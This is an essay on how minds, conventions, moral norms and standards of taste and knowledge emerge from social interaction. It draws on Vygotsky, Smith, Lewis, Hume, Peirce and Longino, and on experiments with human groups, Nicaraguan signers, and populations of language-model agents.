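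It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from argument. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions, in which people's interests could conflict. People learned the selection task as well in the auctions as they did in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this mainly to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information. If bidding works as well as debate, the success of debating groups is weak evidence that reasoning evolved for debate. The results still fit Vygotsky's broader idea rather well, because people applied what they had learned to new reasoning problems.

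Moshman later wrote that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less so, depending on their size and circumstances and on whether people respect reasons and one another. Groups have an advantage on the selection task because it has a correct answer that people can recognise once someone explains it. Many disputes about politics or taste have no such answer.

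### A language that children made

The people in these experiments all grew up with a language. Nicaragua provides a rare case of children who largely had to make their own.

Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua lived among hearing people and seldom met one another. Each family used a few gestures of its own, which linguists call homesign. A school for special education opened in Managua in 1977, and by the early 1980s several hundred deaf children and teenagers had enrolled there or at a nearby vocational school. The teachers tried, without much success, to teach them Spanish through lip-reading. The children signed to each other on the buses and in the playground, and their gestures converged on a common system. Younger children who arrived from the mid-1980s onward learned this system from the older ones and turned it into a richer language.

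Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) asked Nicaraguan signers from successive cohorts to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. When hearing Nicaraguans gesture, they show the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and most signers in the first cohort did the same. Later cohorts more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs resemble the event less but are much more useful, because the sign for rolling can combine with other directions and the sign for going down with other kinds of movement. The later cohorts could not simply have copied this from the first, since most of its signers didn't do it.

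The language also seems to have affected how people thought about other minds. Jennie Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested whether signers understood that someone can believe something false, such as that a toy is still under the bed after a brother has moved it. Adults from the first cohort, who used few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than teenagers from the second. Two years later the adults had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. The samples were tiny, but the change is what Vygotsky would expect, because learning to talk about what others think still helped these adults understand false beliefs after more than twenty years of living among other people.

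The children already had hands, homesigns, a strong wish to communicate and an ability to find patterns in what they saw. Those who joined when young became the most fluent and did most to make the grammar more regular. Isolated homesigners had the same abilities but never developed a full language, so the company of other signers was essential. Company alone was not enough, since no group of chimpanzees has done anything similar.

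### Where did the first mind come from?

If minds come from interaction between minds, the first minds apparently required earlier ones. A particular child can develop a mind by interacting with her parents, who already have minds. But they got theirs from their own parents, and this explanation can't be repeated for ever.

Mead replies that interaction starts without minds. The dogs in his example exchange gestures that neither understands. A newborn baby's cry brings her father long before she knows what crying is for. She learns to expect him, then to cry so that he will come, and later to tell him what she wants. Each kind of exchange needs only the abilities that the previous one produced. This answer can also work for the history of the species, if slightly better anticipation made richer exchanges possible and these favoured brains that could anticipate more. There need not have been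 a first mind, because minds could have developed gradually, as French did from Latin.

I think this answers the charge of circularity, but much still needs a biological explanation. Dogs have barked at each other for thousands of years without developing language. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki at home as if she were their child, and she learned to say about four words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mead himself thought that vocal gestures depend on a sufficiently sophisticated nervous system.

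He also put too much weight on the voice, which he thought special because speakers hear themselves much as others hear them. Parrots hear themselves too, but they make little progress toward language. The deaf children of Managua developed a sign language without hearing anything. His theory is better without this detail about the voice, because the children needed a shared set of signs that each could make and understand.

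The theory also covers only the self, which Mead distinguished from the living individual, who has an immediate experience of the world before reflecting on it. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain without being taught. Social interaction may explain why she can later ask herself whether she is overreacting, but not why she feels pain.

### Dialogue inside a language model

Language models allow a new kind of test because researchers can read what a model writes as it works on a problem and then interfere with it. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before answering. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they argue that these models reason better partly because their traces simulate a conversation among different perspectives, a "society of thought".

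The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including one closely related to each. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the models' reasoning traces and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciliation. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". Its trace contains a proposal to add "deep-seated", followed by the objection that this "wasn't in the original". Gemini found seven perspectives in that trace and only one in the trace from DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model closely related to DeepSeek-R1.

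Across all the problems, DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer questions more than once, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective more than once. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the differences were 46 and 38 points. These figures compare traces on the same problem and adjust for length, so the differences aren't just due to reasoning models writing more. Most of the behaviours were also more common on harder problems, just as the children Vygotsky studied used more private speech when tasks were harder.

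The number of perspectives is harder to interpret. To check Gemini's counts, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates and asked it how many people were talking. Gemini did well, but every debate had at least two speakers, so the check can't show how often it counts several people when one person writes something like "Wait, that can't be right" in a notebook. The LessWrong essay *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* adds that the researchers validated the personality scores for each perspective less thoroughly than their other measures.

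So far this is only a correlation. To test whether dialogue causes better reasoning, Kim and colleagues intervened in two ways, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

In the first intervention, the researchers used a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, they picked a feature that responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation and strengthened it as the model wrote. In the second intervention, they trained copies of two very small models on 500 worked examples, then rewarded them for correct answers. For some copies of each model, the examples were dialogues between characters. For others, a single voice solved the same problems.

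| Intervention | Model | Accuracy with more dialogue | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the "Oh!" feature | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 54.8% | 27.1% (feature left alone) |
| Train on dialogues, after 40 steps of reward | Qwen-2.5-3B | 38% | 28% (single voice) |
| Train on dialogues, after 150 steps of reward | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 18% (single voice) |

Strengthening the feature doubled the accuracy, which is a large effect, and increased all four conversational behaviours. But it also made the model check its results much more often, and "Oh!" may simply prompt the model to look again at what it has written. The LessWrong essay similarly argues that one unknown process inside the model could produce both the dialogue and the better reasoning. Two other results are also reasons for caution. Conversational features picked at random raised accuracy by only about four points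 more than other features did. And when Kim and colleagues suppressed the "Oh!" feature, which reduced the conversational behaviours, accuracy fell only from 27.1 to 23.8 percent.

The training experiment is better evidence because the problems and answers were the same in both conditions. Even so, most of the early benefit came from having any examples. According to the LessWrong essay, after 40 steps a Qwen model had reached 6 percent without examples, 28 percent with examples in a single voice, and 38 percent with dialogue. The single-voice and dialogue Qwen models later ended up almost level, but the Llama models did not. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* on the International Conference on Machine Learning website, which lists the paper for 2026, claims only that models improved faster with dialogue examples than without examples, and doesn't mention the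 single-voice models.

The two sets of examples may also differ in whether they show mistakes. In the sample dialogue that Kim and colleagues print, the characters try something, miss the target and recalculate, while the single voice in the sample monologue goes straight to the answer and verifies it. If these samples are typical, the dialogues also taught the models to recover from mistakes. A fairer comparison would use a single voice that makes the same mistakes and corrects them.

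The experiments therefore provide evidence that examples in the form of dialogue can help small models learn an arithmetic puzzle faster, and that strengthening one conversational feature can help a model solve it. They don't show that an exchange between different perspectives causes either improvement. Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, overstate the result when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage" on hard problems. They build a programme for organising societies of AI agents on this claim. The study's discussion says only that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning that it may be more than a by-product.

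Kim and colleagues also found that dialogue increased when they rewarded a model only for correct answers in the right format. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it by people arguing with each other. The LessWrong essay raises the question of whether traces resemble conversation because conversation is the best way to reason or because the training data contain so much of it. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) identifies a more general assumption behind such work, that human-like approaches are the best ones for models, and lists written-out reasoning among its useful results. Methods that look nothing like a conversation could still work better.

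Vygotsky would probably have found these traces partly familiar, since they suggest that habits of public argument can be useful in private thought. But a child learns those habits from people who know things she doesn't and who respond to her, whereas the voices in a trace all come from one model. If the model has learned something false, every voice may repeat it.

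## How moral norms can arise from interaction

Mead thought people judge themselves by standards they take from others. The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith had already made a similar case about morality in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In *The Impartial Spectator*, a part of that book, Smith imagines someone who grows up without ever meeting another human being. This person could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he has no mirror for either. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he would still have likes and dislikes, such as enjoying some foods and hating being hurt, but it would never occur to him that he had acted unjustly.

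We learn to judge our own conduct by seeing how other people react to it. A boy who takes his sister's bread sees her cry and his father frown, and begins to see what he did as they see it. Adam Smith thinks we approve of our own conduct when we look at it from another person's position and can share the motives behind it. But the people around us may be biased or badly informed, so we learn to ask how someone who knew the facts and had nothing to gain would judge us. Smith calls this imagined judge the impartial spectator.

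Smith's impartial spectator can disagree with everyone present. His example is Jean Calas, an innocent merchant whom the authorities in Toulouse executed in 1762 for the murder of his son. Calas maintained his innocence to the end. The spectator can also share a community's blind spots. Smith noted with dismay that the ancient Greeks left unwanted babies outdoors to die, and that even Plato and Aristotle accepted the custom.

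Nobody can run Smith's experiment, and he may exaggerate. Someone living alone on an island might well pity a bird he had injured. Smith could reply that pitying the bird is not yet judging himself. That seems right, but it means that some of the feelings that go into judging our conduct don't come from society, even though society teaches us to judge it.

Smith explains how a child acquires standards from people who already share them. It is harder to explain how a standard comes to be shared in the first place when each person deals with only a few others. Philosophers and economists have used game theory to work this out.

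### Why a group can stay with the worse convention

In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they were not reconnected. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller calls back, though a rule that the other person calls back would have worked just as well.

The philosopher David Lewis used this example in *Convention* (1969). It is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever fits with what the others do, and more than one arrangement would work. For Lewis, a regularity is a convention when almost everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, prefers to follow it if they do, and would have followed some alternative if the others had. He also requires all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else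 knows it, and so on.

The alternatives need not be equally good. Suppose people meet in random pairs and each chooses A or B. If both choose A they get 1 each, if both choose B they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. When a share *p* of the others chooses A, choosing A earns *p* on average and choosing B earns 2(1 − *p*). A earns more when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means more than two thirds of the others choose A.

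| Share of the others who play A | Average gain from A | Average gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 |

If everyone plays A, anyone who switches to B alone gets nothing. Even if they all know that B is better, they may be unable to leave A unless more than a third of them switch together.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie has used this kind of reasoning to explain foot-binding in China. Parents who left their daughter's feet unbound risked making her unmarriageable as long as other families expected bound feet. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that joined could stop binding without sacrificing its daughter's marriage prospects, and the custom collapsed in about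 a generation. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give more weight to economics, arguing that binding kept girls sitting at handwork and declined when factory goods made that work worthless. Even if they are right about the main cause, the pledges show that some families understood they had to act together.

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how groups reach such states when people copy whoever does well. In the game above, a group that starts with more than two thirds playing A moves towards A, and any other group moves towards B. Skyrms applied the same method to dividing a cake. Two people each demand a share, and if the demands add up to more than the whole, neither gets anything. Most starting populations evolve towards demanding half each, which looks like the beginning of a norm of fairness. But some get stuck in a mixture of greedy people who demand two thirds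 and modest people who demand one third.

The economist Peyton Young asked what happens when people also make occasional mistakes. In a group of thirty people who all play A, each person chooses whatever would have done best against the others in the previous round, but slips 5 percent of the time. The group switches to B only if at least ten people slip in the same round, which happens about once in 860,000 rounds, or more than two thousand years if they play once a day. Switching back to A takes at least twenty simultaneous slips, and the chance of that in any round is below one in a billion billion.

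Young proved that when mistakes are rare, a population in a game like this one spends nearly all its time, in the very long run, in the convention that is harder to leave. Here that is B, the better one, but in other games it can be the worse one. Suppose that in a mismatch the player who chose B loses 3. Then A does better whenever more than a third of the others play it, so the population spends nearly all its time in A, even though everyone would be better off with B. Even when the long run favours B, a population that starts in A may stay there for longer than a human lifetime.

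### Strangers who agree on a name

These theories predict that a whole population can come to share a convention without a leader or anyone aiming at it. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested this on volunteers recruited online. In each round, software paired each player at random with someone they were connected to in a network. Both players typed a name for the same photograph of a face. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody could go into debt. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and they didn't know how many people were playing.

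A simple model called the naming game predicts how a group of agents comes to agree on a name. As *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes it, each agent keeps a list of names. If the listener already has the name the speaker uses, both delete every other name from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), when any agent can meet any other, the total number of conversations needed for agreement grows as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *N* is the number of agents. So in a group four times as large, each member needs only about twice as many conversations.

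In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name had spread to more than 60 percent of the players by round 12 and to all of them between rounds 20 and 22. The same happened in groups of 48 and in a single group of 96. But when each player had only four neighbours, no name became dominant. Neighbours agreed quickly and then kept their local name, so the groups of 24 ended up with several names, the most popular used by only a third of the players on average. Where partners kept changing, early failures to agree prevented these local agreements from forming.

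This is good evidence that wider connection can produce uniformity, as Heylighen's prediction of a worldwide consensus on values requires. However, the players had good reason to agree and did not care which name they agreed on, whereas people who disagree about abortion or the death penalty are not simply trying to match each other. The games also lasted only about thirty rounds, so players in the sparser networks might have settled on one name if they had continued.

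The players also settled on a name without the common knowledge Lewis requires, that the whole group shared it. Everyone who answered a survey after a fully mixed game could report the winning name, but none of them knew how many people were using it. Skyrms, who had no part in the study, told The Durango Herald that such conventions take over quickly and sometimes don't last long, giving teenage slang as an example.

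### A committed quarter

Small groups of activists often try to change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, used the naming task to find out how large such a group has to be to succeed. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. After each group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers introduced a different one and used only that name from then on.

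In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the players, an average of only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the other players adopted it, and at 31 percent all of them did. In one pair of groups, the new name failed to spread in one but succeeded in the other because of a single additional confederate.

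A quarter of the group is enough to replace the old name, even though both names pay the same and the old one should do better until half the group has changed. In the researchers' model, this happens because people respond to what they remember, and they may happen to have met the minority unusually often. Suppose a player remembers her last twelve partners and copies the majority, so she switches if at least seven of them used the new name. If nobody outside the minority has switched yet, the chance of this is about 1.4 percent when the minority is a quarter of the group, but only 0.07 percent when it is 15 percent. Each person who switches makes it a little more likely that others will.

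The result comes from ten groups, and the researchers don't expect the 25 percent figure to hold everywhere. In their model, the threshold falls when people have shorter memories. Centola et al. (2018) also fixed the length of each game beforehand, so the confederates had less time in groups that took longer to agree on the first name (*Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*). *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) notes that earlier estimates of the threshold ranged from 10 to 40 percent and that several observations suggest much smaller groups can change a convention.

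A committed quarter of a group can change the group's norms, whether the change is good or bad. The same process could end a cruel custom or create a false consensus. Centola and his co-authors mention the Chinese government's use of paid or motivated people to steer discussions on social media.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used language models in place of people. Each group usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Llama. The researchers paired the agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five rounds but didn't mention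 a wider population.

Groups of all four models agreed on a letter, and three of the models did so within about fifteen rounds per agent. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Whether large groups agree may depend on the set-up, since *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* reports another study in which agents agreed on arbitrary choices only below a certain group size, which varied with the model.

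The most surprising result is what the researchers call collective bias. Given only Q and M, agents with no history chose each letter about equally often, yet groups settled on one letter much more often than the other. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M more often. Across the likely histories, these agents chose M 51 percent of the time in the first round, 49 percent in the second and 56 percent in the third.

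The difference appeared in agents that had failed twice. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85 percent of the time, while agents with the reverse history went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Small differences like this made matches on M more common, and each match made further matches more likely.

This is a clear case of weak emergence, but the word "collective" may mislead, because each agent already tends to favour M in certain situations. The researchers found this asymmetry by giving a single agent two rounds of history. It does not appear in the first-round test because the agent has no history to react to. The group magnifies this tendency until it determines the outcome. A developer who tests a model only on isolated questions could easily overlook it.

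Committed minorities could also change which letter a group used, but the size they needed varied widely. In one Llama 3 group of 48, a single agent, about 2 percent of the group, was enough to overturn the weaker letter. In a Llama 2 group, overturning the stronger letter took 67 percent, which is a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter even when nobody challenged it.

Later work examines what determines which name wins. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) finds that, in a naming game without rewards, agents that adapt more strongly to one another agree sooner, but a slight bias matters less and chance plays a larger part. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixes models from seven families and finds that the stronger model's name takes over, because larger models more firmly repeat whichever name is most common in their memory. No name in these games is better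 than another, so the stronger model's influence doesn't come from choosing a better name.

### Did the models already know the game?

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, possibly including papers on naming games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, therefore doubt that the agents formed conventions spontaneously. They gave fourteen models the rules and asked each one ten times what the set-up resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a successful choice should be repeated. Many, though fewer, predicted the outcome. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep only the last matched name, which tilts later rounds towards agreement.

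Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the update rule is a standard part of the naming game. When two agents match on Q, that doesn't make the rest of the group adopt it. On training, they asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. A model that believes this should keep its first successful letter, and if every pair did so, the group would stay divided. A memorised ending also could not explain why a group gives up its letter under pressure from a minority.

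I think the reply successfully rebuts the idea that the models were repeating a known result. It doesn't show that they would form conventions without being trained on text about human ones, and Barrie and Törnberg are right that this is very hard to test. Contaminated training data is a serious problem if we want to know how conventions first arose among people. It matters less if we want to predict what groups of AI agents will do when companies deploy them, because those agents will have been trained on the same papers.

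A more important doubt was whether the agents negotiated their conventions or already shared a preference. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran naming games with twelve small models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Ten formed conventions. With five of those ten, the agents matched in each of the first twenty meetings, before there was anything to negotiate, and always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order. With each of these five models, the agents still agreed on a single name, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of about 50. So the agents did some negotiating, but they began with a shared preference for certain names.

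This doesn't refute Flint Ashery and colleagues, who had shuffled the letters from the start and saw many early mismatches. But it shows how easily copies of one model can appear to reach an agreement when they would have made the same choice anyway. The human threshold didn't carry over either. Of the seven models for which Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass, two tipped at 20 percent and five needed 30 percent or more. The way the prompt was written could also determine whether conventions formed. One model formed them in 90 percent of games when the prompt described its character in a sentence, and in none when the same description came as a table. The models were small, so the figures may not apply to the strongest systems, and one researcher did the work alone.

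### From convention to moral norm

In all these games, people benefit from following the convention, but following a moral norm often doesn't benefit the person who does it. In a standard public goods game, four people have 20 points each and may put any of them into a common pool, where each point earns 0.4 for every member of the group. A point in the pool is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 points. Someone who keeps her 20 while the other three contribute everything gets 44. Like the fisherman who won't pay for the harbour wall, she does best if the others contribute and she doesn't.

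Knowing that the others are paying for the village wall gives a villager no selfish reason to pay too. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses this point to distinguish social norms from conventions. To follow a convention, people usually need only expect others to follow it, but with a social norm they must also believe that others think they should follow it, and may be ready to punish them if they don't. Bicchieri calls a rule moral only if people follow it whatever others do or expect. On her view, villagers could pay for their wall for generations because of a social norm, without any of them being morally committed to paying.

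Punishment can encourage cooperation by changing people's incentives. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that contributions rose when players could give up some of their own points to take points from others. But punishment doesn't always have this effect. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter compared sixteen cities and found that in some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had. When Bin Tareaf gave language models the option to punish, contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and they fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Punishment supports a norm only if people punish violations of it and those punished understand what they did wrong.

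The naming games don't include this step. When a player chooses the wrong name, the experimenter takes the same amount of money from both partners, and nobody disapproves of anyone. There is also no sign that the players had internalised the convention, which would mean following it for its own sake, even to their own disadvantage. When enough partners used another name, most players changed too. We would doubt the conscience of someone who broke her promises as soon as a quarter of her neighbours did. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that people can be emotionally attached to established behaviour, and in a version of their model that favours the old convention, a slightly larger minority still overturns it. But this version treats attachment as a stronger preference, whereas Calas maintained his innocence and no number of opponents could have changed his mind.

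Tomasello thinks the sense of obligation begins when two partners commit themselves to a joint goal. Each may then reproach the other for letting them both down, and in time learns to reproach himself in the same way. Children later extend this attitude from a partner to the whole group. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Tomasello showed young children how to play a made-up game called "daxing". When a puppet then played it differently, many three-year-olds protested that this was not how the game went. They had lost nothing, so they seem to have been enforcing a rule. But they may have thought only that the puppet was playing the game wrongly, not that it had done something immoral.

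Reasons help to explain the difference between conventions and moral norms. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that children usually accept that a school could let pupils call teachers by their first names. Most don't accept that it could make hitting all right, because hitting hurts. The fact that everyone else does it is a good reason to drive on the left in Britain, but a poor reason to beat a child. Driving on the right in Britain is also morally wrong, because it may kill somebody. The choice of side is a convention, but the duty not to endanger people is not, or at least nobody has shown that it arose in the same way.

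The people in the naming games couldn't offer each other reasons, because they saw only the names their partners typed. The language-model agents were instructed to give a reason with every choice, in a prompt that Barrie and Törnberg reproduce. But the agents' memories contained only choices, outcomes and scores, so no agent ever read another's reason or could object to it.

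## How standards of taste and knowledge can arise from interaction

Reasons don't always bring people to agree, especially about taste. If one friend is moved by a concert and another is bored, they can discuss it at length without either finding a mistake in what the other felt. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how one judgement of taste can be better than another if beauty exists only in the feelings of whoever perceives it. He was sure that some judgements are better, and thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as plainly wrong as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife.

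Hume looks for the standard of taste in people rather than in works. He defines it as the joint verdict of true judges, who notice fine detail, have long practice with the art, have compared many works, are not prejudiced for or against the artist, and have the good sense to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose. These judges resemble Smith's impartial spectator, since in both cases we correct our own reaction by asking how someone better placed would react. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, readers who know only "Of the Standard of Taste" miss how closely Hume connected taste with the rest of his philosophy.

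Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show what noticing fine detail means. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. On his account, a good poem is one that true judges admire, but a true judge must have practice in good poetry, so we seem unable to identify either without first identifying the other. The philosopher Peter Kivy replied in 1967 that we can recognise several of a true judge's qualities, such as good sense and freedom from prejudice, without knowing which art is good. For instance, we can check whether a critic is related to the poet. Practice could mean wide reading, in bad poetry as well as good. This reply removes the circularity,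 but it doesn't show that what true judges detect makes a work better or worse. In Hume's story of two wine tasters, the key found in the barrel proves that the men can detect iron, but not that a taste of iron makes wine worse.

Hume names a second standard, the general rules of art, and *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* examines why he needed both. He thought the rules come from experience of what has pleased people in different ages and countries, as Homer pleased readers in Athens and, two thousand years later, in Paris. Such long admiration suggests more than fashion, though it is partly due to schools teaching Homer because earlier schools had. Hume also accepts that some differences in taste are blameless, since a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

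Hume also warns that people often agree only in words. In the essay (Hume Texts Online), he remarks that the people who invented the word "charity" taught the lesson "be charitable" better than any lawgiver who put it in a book. Everyone favours charity, and elegance in a poem, because the words themselves are terms of praise. People disagree when they have to decide whether a particular poem is elegant. So when Heylighen calls basic values effectively universal, we need to know whether people agree about cases or only about words.

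### Eight charts for the same songs

Long admiration would be better evidence of quality if people had formed it independently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts measured how seeing other people's choices affects which songs become popular. On a website known as the Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers placed the others at random in one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier members of that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. One version of the experiment showed the songs in a grid in no particular order. Another listed them with the most downloaded at the top, which made the influence stronger.

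The eight worlds ended up with different hits, so quality alone did not decide success. When people could see the download counts, the gap between popular and unpopular songs widened, and a song's share of the downloads varied more from one world to another. Both effects grew when the influence was stronger. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among the people who chose alone, but it reached number one in one of the eight worlds and number 40 in another.

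A song's place on a chart therefore reflects both quality and chance. The best songs rarely did badly in any world, but "Lockdown" topped one chart because early listeners happened to download it and others followed. Nothing in the song explains why this happened in that world and not elsewhere. A listener there couldn't tell whether a song had succeeded through quality or chance, because she saw only one chart. We can't tell with real hits either, since we can't replay history to see what else might have been popular.

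In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts turned the chart upside down, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and let 12,207 more people use the site. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that many of them listened to songs at the top of the false chart and didn't like them.

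"Quality" in these experiments means only popularity among people who chose alone, so Hume's judges might have disliked all 48 songs. The counts also did not clearly change anyone's standards. When Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the 2006 data in 2012, they found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but had little effect on whether people downloaded a song once they had heard it. On this reading, listeners still judged the songs by their own taste.

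### Communities that correct themselves

Unlike a song's fans, a theory's supporters can sometimes be proved wrong by experiment, so inquirers need not rely on popularity alone. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) built his account of truth on this possibility. For Peirce, the truth is the opinion on which everyone who investigates would eventually agree. He knew that agreement is easy to produce in other ways, for example when a state teaches one doctrine and punishes anyone who doubts it, so he wanted a method that makes our beliefs depend on something our thinking can't affect. Physicists have measured the speed of light with the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, with a toothed wheel and with a rotating mirror. Their early figures differed but converged as the methods improved, because light travels at the same speed whatever anyone expects.

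We cannot tell from Peirce's definition when we have reached the final opinion. A community that agrees today may have stopped inquiring too soon. So later writers asked what a community must be like now for its agreement to deserve trust.

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton proposed four norms of science. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim regardless of the nationality, religion or class of the person making it. Communism, as he called it, makes findings common property. Disinterestedness keeps private gain from deciding what scientists report, and organised scepticism exposes every claim to criticism. Merton didn't suppose that scientists are unusually virtuous. A chemist publishes her results partly because she gets credit only for discoveries that others know about, and she reports them honestly partly because rivals will check them.

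Scientists often don't follow the norms Merton described. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and reported in 1974 that their colleagues regarded some of the most stubborn and partisan among them as the most outstanding. Many defended partisanship, arguing that a new idea may be abandoned early if nobody fights for it. Merton could still be right, because a community can be sceptical even if its members are not, as long as they are stubborn about different things. But the standards that are good for a community may then differ from the habits that are good for each member.

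The philosopher Helen Longino explains why the differences matter. Evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions, and people who share an assumption seldom notice it. Anthropologists who took for granted that men's hunting drove human evolution saw hunting tools in ancient chipped stones. Others, who thought women's gathering had been at least as important, saw tools for digging up and preparing plants. The stones alone couldn't decide between them. Longino therefore calls a community objective to the extent that it meets four conditions:

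1. It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Its members change their views in response to criticism.
3. It has public standards to which critics can appeal.
4. It treats members as intellectual equals, apart from differences in their expertise.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. Tobacco companies paid for criticism of the research on smoking and cancer for decades, and a community that had to satisfy every critic could never have concluded anything. Longino can reply that criticism must also meet the public standards, and that people who repeat an objection after others have answered it are failing the second condition themselves. This reply works in clear cases, but someone has to decide whether a critic has been answered, and the community that decides may itself have the blind spot.

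### What makes an idea spread

Merton and Longino describe how inquirers ought to treat ideas. Heylighen (1997), in *Objective, subjective and intersubjective selectors of knowledge*, asks which ideas communities in fact accept, and lists thirteen criteria that favour an idea:

| Kind | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Objective | distinctiveness, invariance, controllability |
| Subjective | individual utility, coherence, simplicity, novelty |
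| Intersubjective | publicity, expressivity, formality, collective utility, conformity, authority |

In this scheme, an idea has invariance if what it describes recurs at other times and for other observers, and controllability if people can use it to make things happen. Heylighen (1995) writes on the Principia Cybernetica website that the subjective criteria measure how easily an individual will accept an idea, while the intersubjective criteria measure how readily it can spread through a community. He thinks science differs from other kinds of knowledge because scientists deliberately check ideas against the objective criteria.

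The history of stomach ulcers shows how the criteria can conflict. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, often brought on by stress. This explanation was simple, agreed with the belief that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid, and had the authority of the textbooks. Then the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in ulcer patients. Their idea did badly on coherence, conformity and authority. But other laboratories found the same bacterium, and ulcers seldom returned after doctors killed it with antibiotics. Doctors resisted the idea for about a decade before the objective criteria outweighed the others.

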